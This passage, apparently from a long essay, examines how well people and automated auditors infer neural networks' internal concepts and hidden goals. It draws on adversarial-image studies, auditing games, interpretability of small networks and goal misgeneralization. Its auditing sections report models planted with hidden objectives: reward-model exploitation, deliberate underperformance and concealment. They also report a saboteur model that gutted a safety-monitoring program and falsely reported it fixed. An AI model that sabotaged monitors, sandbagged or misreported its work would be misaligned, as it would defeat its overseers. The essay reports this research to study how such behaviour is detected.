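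Later work has weakened the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Fabian Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that some measures of similarity go up because networks are larger. With a correction for size, networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, but the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Sophia Koepke and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with millions of items instead of a thousand, and agreement fell sharply. In a small collection, a dog's nearest neighbours may be any other dogs, but in a very large one they have to be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. The networks seem to share broad categories more than fine ones.

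Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2025 by showing that two networks can behave identically and have very different internal structures. They compared networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had bred some of them over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and the researchers trained others in the standard way to copy the results. Changing a single weight in a bred network could open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in its trained copy distorted the picture in no sensible way. These networks are tiny, and large ones may be better organized.

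Even if all networks agreed on their categories, those categories might still differ from ours. Huh and colleagues have some evidence of a match for colour. When they arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs, the arrangement resembled the one that people perceive. But agreement about categories doesn't imply agreement about goals. If a network and its observer both distinguish signs from floors, the observer is more likely to have the right features on her list, but she still doesn't know whether the cart is heading for the sign or the floor.

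### Simple for the network and simple for us

Training might choose between such goals by favouring the simpler one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven yes/no inputs and give one yes/no answer. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. Networks with random weights produce simple rules again and again, whereas if every rule were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. A rule's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity increases. When Mingard and colleagues changed the starting weights to weaken this preference for simple rules, trained networks became worse at extending simple patterns to new inputs.

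A preference like this would greatly help guessers who shared it. Only ten of the cart's 1,023 possible goals involve a single feature. If the network strongly favours those ten and the observer knows it, she gains log₂(1023/10) ≈ 6.7 bits of guidance.

She may not share the network's sense of simplicity. A child can understand the rule "answer yes if an odd number of the seven inputs are yes", but networks that learn in the usual way from some of the 128 cases generally fail to extend it to the rest. Conversely, a single unit in a network can compute a rule that gives each input its own weight, such as 3.1 or −0.7, and answers yes if the total is above 2.4. Few people watching the answers would guess that rule.

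The ten single features are not equally simple for the cart either. A blue floor fills much of the camera image with one colour, which a network can detect with very little arithmetic. A sign is small, and the network has to recognise its shape from many distances and angles. An observer would probably think of the sign first, because to her it means "pharmacy". Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that a network's preference for simplicity depends on its components. So guessers need to know what is simple for a particular kind of network, and they can learn this only by studying such networks.

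### What the arguments predict

The arguments make different predictions for models trained only on text, for models that engineers train further by reward, and for agents trained only by reward:

| Argument | Text only | Text, then reward | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of possible minds | Human text keeps guesses fairly good | Guesses get worse as reward training continues | Guesses are worst |
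| Anthropomorphic optimism | Little effect, since the score rewards only prediction | People overlook unwelcome ways to score well | The same, and no human habits limit what the network tries |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | People can usually tell a character's aims from its mistakes | They can do so only where the character remains human-like | They need other evidence, such as how training worked |
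| Human-like characters | Guesses are good once people know which character is active | Guesses are good as long as the character lasts | No help |
| Shared categories | Familiar features | Familiar features | Familiar features, if the training world resembles ours |
| Simplicity | Helps where the network's sense of simplicity matches ours | The same | The same |

A model trained only on text has no single goal beyond continuing the text. It can sound like a saint in one document and a swindler in the next, so people have to guess which character fits the text, a skill that readers of novels have practiced often.

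The two sides differ most over models that engineers train further by reward, which include today's leading chatbots. The persona view implies that reward training changes which character the model plays, while the arguments against transfer imply that it can produce behaviour that fits no character. There are signs of such behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reported that the reasoning OpenAI's o3 model wrote out before answering contained ordinary words such as "watchers" and "overshadow" where they had no clear meaning. Reward had shaped that reasoning without requiring it to make sense to a reader. But most of it was still readable English, so reward training had changed the model's human habits without removing them.

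For agents trained only by reward, the best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its network still represented many concepts that human players use, such as king safety. Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were absent from human games, and in 2025 they reported teaching some of them to four grandmasters. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which suggests that experts can learn a network's concepts even when they don't think of them on their own. But chess has the same rules for people and networks, and everyone already knew that AlphaZero's goal was to win.

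## Controlled tests of people's guesses about networks

The grandmasters knew AlphaZero's goal, so their success does not show how well people guess when they don't know what a network is doing. Researchers have tested this with networks whose behaviour or training they could check. Early tests used networks that label pictures, and later ones used language models, including some in which researchers had planted an objective for others to find.

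### Pictures made to fool a network

An image classifier is a network that gives a picture a label from a fixed list. The list for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use for training, has 1,000 labels, such as "bagel" and "power drill". By 2013 researchers had discovered how to make adversarial images, which are pictures that a classifier labels confidently but in a way that seems absurd to people.

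Some adversarial images start as ordinary photographs. To make a classifier label an elephant "clock", a program does roughly the following:

1. It runs the photograph through the classifier, which gives a probability to each label.
2. It works out, for each point in the picture, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "clock".
3. It changes every point slightly in the direction that helps, keeping each one within a set distance of its original value.
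4. It repeats these steps until the classifier's answer is "clock".

This is much like training, except that the program adjusts the picture instead of the weights. People usually still see an elephant. Other adversarial images, called fooling images, never show anything in particular. A program can produce them by repeatedly making random changes to patterns and keeping the ones that the classifier labels most confidently. It may end up with a set of slanting lines that the classifier labels "baseball".

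Predicting a network's label for an image raises the same difficulty as predicting where the hospital cart will go, even though a label is not a goal. In ordinary photographs, the features a person relies on usually appear together with those the network relies on. An adversarial image separates them, as a blue floor leading to the laundry would in the cart's case.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict the labels machines give these images. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and told most of them about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants had to guess the machine's answers. The first experiment used 48 fooling images and AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. Participants saw each image with AlexNet's label and another label picked at random from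 the rest of the set, and they chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, which was 98% in the first experiment and at least 81% in all the others. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure reveals little about how often people were right. In one experiment, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, so someone guessing at random would agree with AlexNet about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who agreed with it twice or more as above chance, along with half of those who agreed with it once, so 45% of random guessers would count as above chance.

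Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement from the original data. The last column converts it into bits of guidance:

| What participants saw | Choices | Average agreement | Chance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with AlexNet's label and a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% | 0.6 |
| The same images, with AlexNet's first and second choices | 2 | 62% | 50% | 0.3 |
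| The same images, with all the labels | 48 | 10% | 2% | 2.3 |
| Images like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| Handwritten digits with some points altered | 9 | 16% | 11% | 0.5 |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Computer models of objects with an altered surface | 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.3 |

People did better than chance in every test. With 48 labels they scored 2.3 bits, more than with ape gestures. But AlexNet's label was on average about the ninth most popular choice, and for 21 of the 48 images people agreed with AlexNet no more often than expected by chance. A few images accounted for much of the success, including one that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" and that looked like a chain-link fence.

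Zhou and Firestone also showed the 48 images to another group and asked "What is this?" rather than what a machine would say. The average agreement was again 10%. People who tried to think like a machine did no better than people who just said what they saw, so they may not have been using a separate skill for guessing about networks. They were right when the network's response happened to match their own perception. This fits Peirce's idea that hypotheses come to us much as perceptions do, and suggests that such guesses will fail wherever a network responds to something people don't see.

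Participants did better on later trials with the static images, possibly because practice helped. However, nobody told them whether they were right, and all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so they may have improved by ruling out the ones they had already used.

### How much depends on the choices

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough clues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. One of the fooling images contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano", which clearly suits it better than "penguin". So they took ten of the images and asked a hundred people to choose between the network's label and three others that also suited the picture. For the orange curve, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Another hundred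 people saw the same images with random alternatives and agreed with the network half the time. People's guidance was therefore one bit with random alternatives, but only about 0.2 bits with suitable ones.

The researchers deliberately made this test hard by picking labels that looked plausible to them. But the network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" when choosing from all 1,000 labels, including the three that people found just as good. It was responding to something that distinguished the picture from a lighter or a lamp, and people either didn't notice it or didn't think it mattered.

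The choice of images matters as much as the choice of labels. When Dujmović and colleagues used the standard method to make their own images resembling static, people could not match any of them to the network's labels better than chance. In another experiment, they used several fooling images for the same label. People shown the images that others had rated most like the label did well, while people shown those rated least like it did worse than chance. The low score is unsurprising because those images were chosen for looking unlike the label, but the network was equally confident about both sets.

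Dujmović and colleagues also chose 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled confidently and in the same way, because failing to predict one network's labels might not mean much if the images exploited quirks of that network. Given three plausible alternatives, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by chance. They agreed with one another more often than with the networks, so they weren't guessing at random. They shared a guess distribution that did not fit these objects, like the guesser in the invented table who did well in mechanics and worse than chance in a new field.

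Adversarial images have no natural population from which to draw a fair sample, so neither 74% nor 28.5% measures how often people can predict classifiers in general. Zhou and Firestone also accept that people could hardly have named the labels without some idea of the options. These people chose between hypotheses supplied by someone else, as did the participants who watched a circle move towards one of three letters.

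### Changes too small to matter

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could decipher the subtlest adversarial images, in which a program changes every pixel very slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found that such changes affect people slightly (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023).

In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. A program had altered one copy to push classifiers towards one label, such as "cat", and the other towards a different label, such as "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat in some rounds and more like a truck in others, even if the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. Asking both questions about the same pair ruled out the possibility that people always preferred the clearer copy.

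The smallest changes altered the brightness of each pixel by no more than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People still chose the copy that the change favoured on 52% of trials. A classifier that had played no part in making the images chose it on 85%. The effect on people is so weak that one person would need about 2,500 trials before a score of 52% was two standard deviations above chance. Larger changes had a larger effect, but people remained far less sensitive than the classifier.

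This closely parallels Peirce and Jastrow's pressure experiments, where answers that seemed arbitrary were right more often than chance. In both cases the effect appeared only because people had to answer. But Veerabadran's participants were judging pictures, not guessing how a network would classify them. They shared with the networks a slight sensitivity to the same patterns. This sensitivity, about 0.06 bits, would be of no practical use for predicting a classifier.

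The experiments suggest that people may match some network designs better than others. Veerabadran and colleagues altered images using two kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture, while a self-attention network can compare distant parts of it directly. Participants tended to find the images from the self-attention network more like the intended object. That network also relied more on shape, and its changes to the images followed the edges of objects more closely. Today's large language models are also based on self-attention, but a preference between two sets of pictures is not evidence of how well people can predict those models.

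### From one answer to the next

People who use a language model guess at what it can do. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a physics problem may trust it with arithmetic, as they would trust a physicist. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people make these inferences and when those inferences are wrong.

Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The researchers then showed how a model had answered a different question and let the participant revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 sets on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. They did not name a model, so participants could not rely on its reputation.

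Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, didn't change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were more likely to change someone's mind. The changes followed enough of a pattern that the researchers could train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict them. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A rule that considered only whether the model being judged had answered the previous question correctly did so 60% of the time. So people share habits for generalizing about language models, as they do for guessing rules in grid puzzles.

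The habits led people to make understandable mistakes. Participants who saw a correct answer about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality rests on became more confident that the model could tell a clearly immoral act from a harmless one. But Llama-2, a model from 2023, answered the Hume question correctly and failed to pick out the immoral act when one of the choices was a stabbing. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a sum wrong, and it followed one set of football players changing positions but lost track in an almost identical puzzle. In a person, each pair of abilities would nearly always go together.

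To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each one. For each question, let y be 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let b be the probability that people would have given to a right answer. The score is the average of

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

divided by the highest value that it could have reached. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. If α is 1, right and wrong answers count equally, and GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, scored highest. If α is 99, which suits someone who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly.

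The scores support this less than the ranking suggests. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, so people would have given it, on average, roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392, which implies about 61%. The difference is tiny, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program's estimates of people's beliefs.

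More strikingly, people would have expected all eight models to answer most of these questions correctly, but the models got every one wrong. One example of a model's work was not enough for people to see where it would fail. Today's models would get far more of the questions right, and people have had more time to get used to them, so we can't infer from the study how well people predict current systems. The study also concerned what models can do, and a person could know that exactly without knowing which outcome a model will pursue.

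### A hidden objective

Researchers have tested guesses about goals more directly in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and another group tries to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025.

Marks and colleagues planted an objective concerning reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained a language model on documents about flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide why. The model also exploited other flaws from the documents, though nothing in its training had rewarded this. It therefore seemed to have a general goal of giving whatever answers it had learned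 that reward models score highly, rather than just a list of habits.

This tests abduction well because the surprising facts don't suggest their explanation. An investigator might suspect a sponsor if a model keeps recommending bottled water, or poor training data if it puts chocolate in a strange recipe, but each hypothesis would make only one of the observations "a matter of course", in Peirce's phrase. The investigator has to see what the habits have in common, and few people would readily guess that a chatbot is doing what the program that scores it supposedly rewards.

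Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it text and read its replies. The successful teams combined data searches with internal inspection and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. Their success is weak evidence for intuition, because the training data contained the documents about reward models, and an investigator who found them could read the main idea instead of guessing it. But only one team failed, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill or luck.

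In another game from 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues trained models to deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators who could only observe the models' behavior could not identify which ones were doing this.

### Automated investigators

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models as investigators, because the models can start afresh each time. This lets researchers measure how often a given approach leads to the right hypothesis.

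Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test of an automated investigator on the game by Marks and colleagues. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that reveal its internal activity. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was a tendency to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators at once and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

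If the investigators' mistakes had been independent, ten attempts with a 13% chance of success each would have included at least one success 75% of the time. The actual figure may have been lower because the investigators tended to overlook the same things, or because some found the objective but the program that combined their reports left it out. In either case, running more copies of an investigator adds hypotheses more slowly than this calculation predicts.

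Anthropic found that the tools for searching the data and inspecting the model were essential to the successes. In one run, an internal tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this just by asking the model questions. Three of the four human teams succeeded, which is a better record than 13% or 42%, but four teams are too few for a firm comparison. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the investigator, which may have inflated its results.

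Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to cover a much wider range of cases. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and becoming drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. They planted each behaviour in one language model by training it on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and in another by training it on documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then made two versions of each model, using a different method to train each version not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

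The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. At the end of each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| Tool, in addition to chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
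| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques worked no better than chatting, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have tried plain text, it never did. Much of the helper's value therefore came from trying things the investigator would not have tried.

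This task has no chance level, because the investigator's guesses could be about anything. But someone with a list of the 14 behaviours could name ten at random, without looking at the model, and succeed 71% of the time (10/14). The investigator did worse than this even with its best tool. Nearly all the difficulty lay in thinking of the right hypothesis, which is the step that Peirce assigned to instinct.

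### Where the right hypothesis came from

Sheshadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion from reading the investigations. They write that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, but that "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard".

One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI, which the model expressed only when a user raised specific legislation. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight runs when it had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can often name. The tool picked out features related to regulation and criticism of governments, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. As with the cart's blue floor, the guess was easy to test once something had suggested it.

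Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everybody else normally. An investigator who never claimed to work there would have seen nothing unusual, and inspecting the model's internal activity didn't help. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who said they were from Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

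A good clue was sometimes not enough for the investigator to find the hidden behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed towards the cheating, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. With the increasingly cheerful model, the investigator had summaries that explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but it mistook this for flattery. That familiar hypothesis fitted the evidence well enough to keep it from thinking of the correct one, much as "numbers that go up by two" did for Wason's students.

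Some tools led investigators to bad hypotheses. The summaries in the table came from Petri, an automated tester that starts from prewritten instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries often tested whether the model was trying to preserve itself, an idea that rarely came up otherwise. They asked the model about a third as many questions as usual, and found strong concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. But the summaries also helped them notice when a model agreed with users' mistakes, which they found in 41 runs, compared with 17 without. The instructions had steered investigators towards some hypotheses and away from others, so whether they helped depended on which behaviour the model had.

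An automated investigator is a network trained largely on human writing, so its guesses may share human habits. It can try far more prompts than a person can. But if people have seldom written about a certain kind of goal, a model trained on their writing may be slow to suggest it too.

In January 2026 Anthropic tested whether a person and an automated investigator could together identify models trained to sabotage the company's work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used three saboteurs and two harmless models for comparison. The automated investigator held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. Coin tosses would give this result once in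 32 attempts, or random picks once in ten if the person knew there were three saboteurs.

The tester's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these disappeared when it averaged its results over thousands of conversations, many containing unrelated bad behaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those the tester had rated as bizarre. One model, asked to repair a program that monitored AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had emptied the program's lists of things to look for and reported that the program was fixed.

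This shows that a person can recognise important evidence that an automated summary leaves out. But the task was much easier than finding an unknown objective, because Bowman already knew he was looking for sabotage and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide it.

### Goals that people thought of

In all these games, a person had to think of the objective before anyone could plant it. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench each fit into a short English sentence, and most resemble human faults such as flattery, bias or cheating. The investigators, human or automated, therefore had to find something that someone with similar habits of thought had already imagined. The grid puzzles that people solve so well have the same limitation. High scores in an auditing game would not show that people could find a goal that nobody had chosen and that had no convenient name.

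The planted behaviours are harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained the models to deny them, and a goal that arises by accident need not come with any tendency to hide it. But Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that brief additional training of this kind changes a model narrowly, which may leave clear traces. A goal that developed gradually over all of training might be more spread out and harder to detect.

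Some ways of planting a behaviour can also give the model a written description of it. When researchers trained models on documents describing the behaviour, an investigator with the plain-text tool and a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. Having these models continue plain text could reproduce some of what the documents said. When the models had learned from demonstrations instead, and had the more effective training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points above chatting.

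## Case reports and recorded forecasts about networks

When nobody has planted a behaviour in a network, the training data contains no description of it and no colleague knows the right answer. Researchers have to work out what the network does before anyone can judge a guess about it. They have done this for several small networks, and in a few cases people recorded their predictions before seeing the result.

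### A network that adds on a clock face

Modular addition works like a clock, where the numbers start again after 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small networks to do such sums and then worked out how the networks did them. The main example, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises, used a clock with 113 numbers, which gives 12,769 possible sums. Someone guessing the method might suggest a memorised table of answers, or ordinary addition followed by subtracting 113 when the total is too large.

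The trained network did neither. It turned each number into an angle on a circle, represented the angle by its cosine and sine, and added the angles with identities from school trigonometry. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, and the sum 8 + 6 goes like this:

1. Eight o'clock is 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. Six o'clock is 180 degrees, with cosine −1 and sine 0.
2. The cosine of the combined angle is cosine × cosine − sine × sine, or (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5.
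3. The sine of the combined angle is sine × cosine + cosine × sine, or (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87.
4. For each possible answer, the network computes the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the combined angle. This is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock, so it answers 2.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves little room for error. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains that the network uses several "key frequencies". In effect, it does the sum on several circles at once and adds up the scores. On a circle where each number is 40/113 of a turn from the next, the neighbours of the right answer score −0.61.

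Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the weights and by testing the effect of removing parts of the calculation. For these networks, the finding is about as secure as any in the field. They present the method as something they found by taking the networks apart, so there is no earlier guess to score. A guess that the networks used a memorised table would have been right early in training, when they memorised answers. They then gradually built up the rotation method and finally lost the memorised answers.

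Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks often did not add by rotation, although it was natural to suppose that they would. These networks also placed the numbers on a circle, but then took the midpoint of the two being added. On a clock, 8 + 6 gives 2, and the midpoint of eight o'clock and six o'clock lies in the direction of seven. The sum 1 + 1 also gives 2, but its midpoint is at one o'clock, directly opposite seven. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through one and seven, so the line gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza method, and the rotation method the Clock.

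The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. Ten and four also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often ran several imperfect copies of the method in parallel, which can make up for such failures. Some networks used still more complicated methods. The method a network learned depended on details such as its width, and a small change could switch it abruptly from one method to another.

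Later work partly restored the original generalisation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one procedure that finds a number by combining rough information about its position on several cycles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and the same trigonometric identities in a network that produces its answers as images. Someone who guessed "waves" for each new network would therefore have a good record, better than the mixed one from guessing "clock". Few people add by trigonometry, so either guess would come from reading about earlier networks.

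### Black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers did have a guess about a network trained on the board game Othello, and it was nearly right. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves until it could continue a game with legal moves. The network never received a picture of the board or the rules. They guessed that it kept a record of each square as black, white or empty, and looked for that record inside it.

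Li and colleagues looked for a record of the board using probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of those numbers, did poorly, but a more flexible, non-linear probe read the board accurately. When they altered the internal record, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. The network seemed to keep track of the board but represent it in a complicated way.

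Nanda and other colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the representation was simple. For each square, it distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate from the fourth of the network's eight layers onwards.

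The reason that linear probes had failed to find the colours is easy to see from the four possible cases:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

"Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A weighted sum has to count "mine" either towards black or towards white, so it cannot get all four cases right. A non-linear probe can use the turn to convert "mine" to black or white.

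Li and colleagues were right that the network kept track of the board, but they described its record of the discs as a spectator would, in terms of black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Someone who had thought about the task as the player to move could have guessed this in advance. The mistake was hard to notice because the non-linear probe was flexible enough to work well even with a slightly wrong description.

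The corrected finding has held up. Adding the "mine" or "yours" pattern for a square changes which moves the network predicts as legal, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from seven other types of language model. But Othello is a favourable case for human guessers. Researchers chose it for its small, well-defined world, which anyone can describe, and the board was a reasonable first guess.

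### Agents that ran past the coin

Researchers also made good guesses about misgeneralised goals before anyone had demonstrated such goals in experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

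Langosco and colleagues took two of their other tests from earlier proposals. One, based on an idea Evan Hubinger suggested in 2020, trained a mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. After training, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The other, which Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, used a maze where an agent earns points by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When it was given twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it could not use, and only then opened the remaining chests.

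Few correct guesses about what networks would pursue are as clearly dated as these. But Hubinger and Barnett chose situations to make a particular mistake likely, as the blue floor does for the hospital cart. Their success shows that people can think of a misleading feature when they design the world that contains it. It is weaker evidence that someone given a finished network could identify the feature.

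Even in CoinRun, the agent's goal was unclear. It ran to the end of the level, which fit both "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end". Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". But they also found that another part of the network, the critic, which estimates future reward during training, had learned to associate reward with a location, so one network could contain two different substitutes for the coin.

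Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, independently replicated the CoinRun result. They also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went to coins in any position. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The agent's success rate alone would have been a misleading measure of whether it sought the coin, because an agent crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels when the coin was no longer always at the end, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference might come from the standard agent's greater skill at staying alive.

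An obvious description of an agent's goal can rely too much on human categories. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to follow colour more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested many more agents and combinations of objects, and traced the preference to particular colour channels, the separate red, green and blue values in a digital image. People see yellow as a single colour, but the image stores it as high values in both red and green. Agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training could also have different preferences, so no guess based on the training task alone could have been right about all of them.

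### Predictions about the mouse

Around the start of March 2023, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), invited readers to predict what his team had found in one of these networks. The network had been trained to move a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Many of the questions were about mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The team published its results on 11 March in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.

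Five readers gave probabilities for some of the questions below. One of them had already talked to the team about its results. The table leaves out another reader who mentioned other work on a related game and may have written much later.

| Prediction | Readers' probabilities | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a single goal that it plans for | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 10% | No |
| It contains something obviously readable that steers it | 50%, 65%, 70%, 90% | Yes |
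| The team will conclude that one part pursues the cheese and another the corner | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70% | Partly, but the goals are "richer" |
| Changing at most 0.01% of its internal numbers can send it to a range of places in three-quarters of mazes | 10%, 15%, 15%, 35%, 40% | One number is often enough, but with no overall success rate |

A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the result, counting true as 1 and false as 0, then average the squares. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The readers score about 0.01 on the single goal and 0.12 on the readable steering, so they did well on both.

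The score for steering depends on what the question meant. The team found that a part of the network about halfway through tracked the cheese's position. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, they could often draw the mouse to another place, most reliably in the upper right of the maze. A fifth reader had given a probability of 99% if detecting the cheese counted, but only 15% if the steering had to be close to the final output. After the results appeared, a commenter similarly suggested that these numbers might record where the cheese is rather than form part of a goal. Turner replied that changing the agent's record of the cheese's position is one way to change what it pursues.

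The readers did worst where they agreed with the team. All four who answered thought it more likely than not that the team would find one part of the network pursuing the cheese and another pursuing the corner. The team had expected this too, and had dismissed mazes that did not fit as "exceptions". They later called this "a mistake we only recently realized". They still thought the mouse had some sort of corner goal, but its behaviour did not reduce to a combination of pursuing the cheese and pursuing the corner. The two-goal hypothesis was natural for anyone who knew how the mouse had trained, and it fitted well enough that people overlooked the evidence against it.

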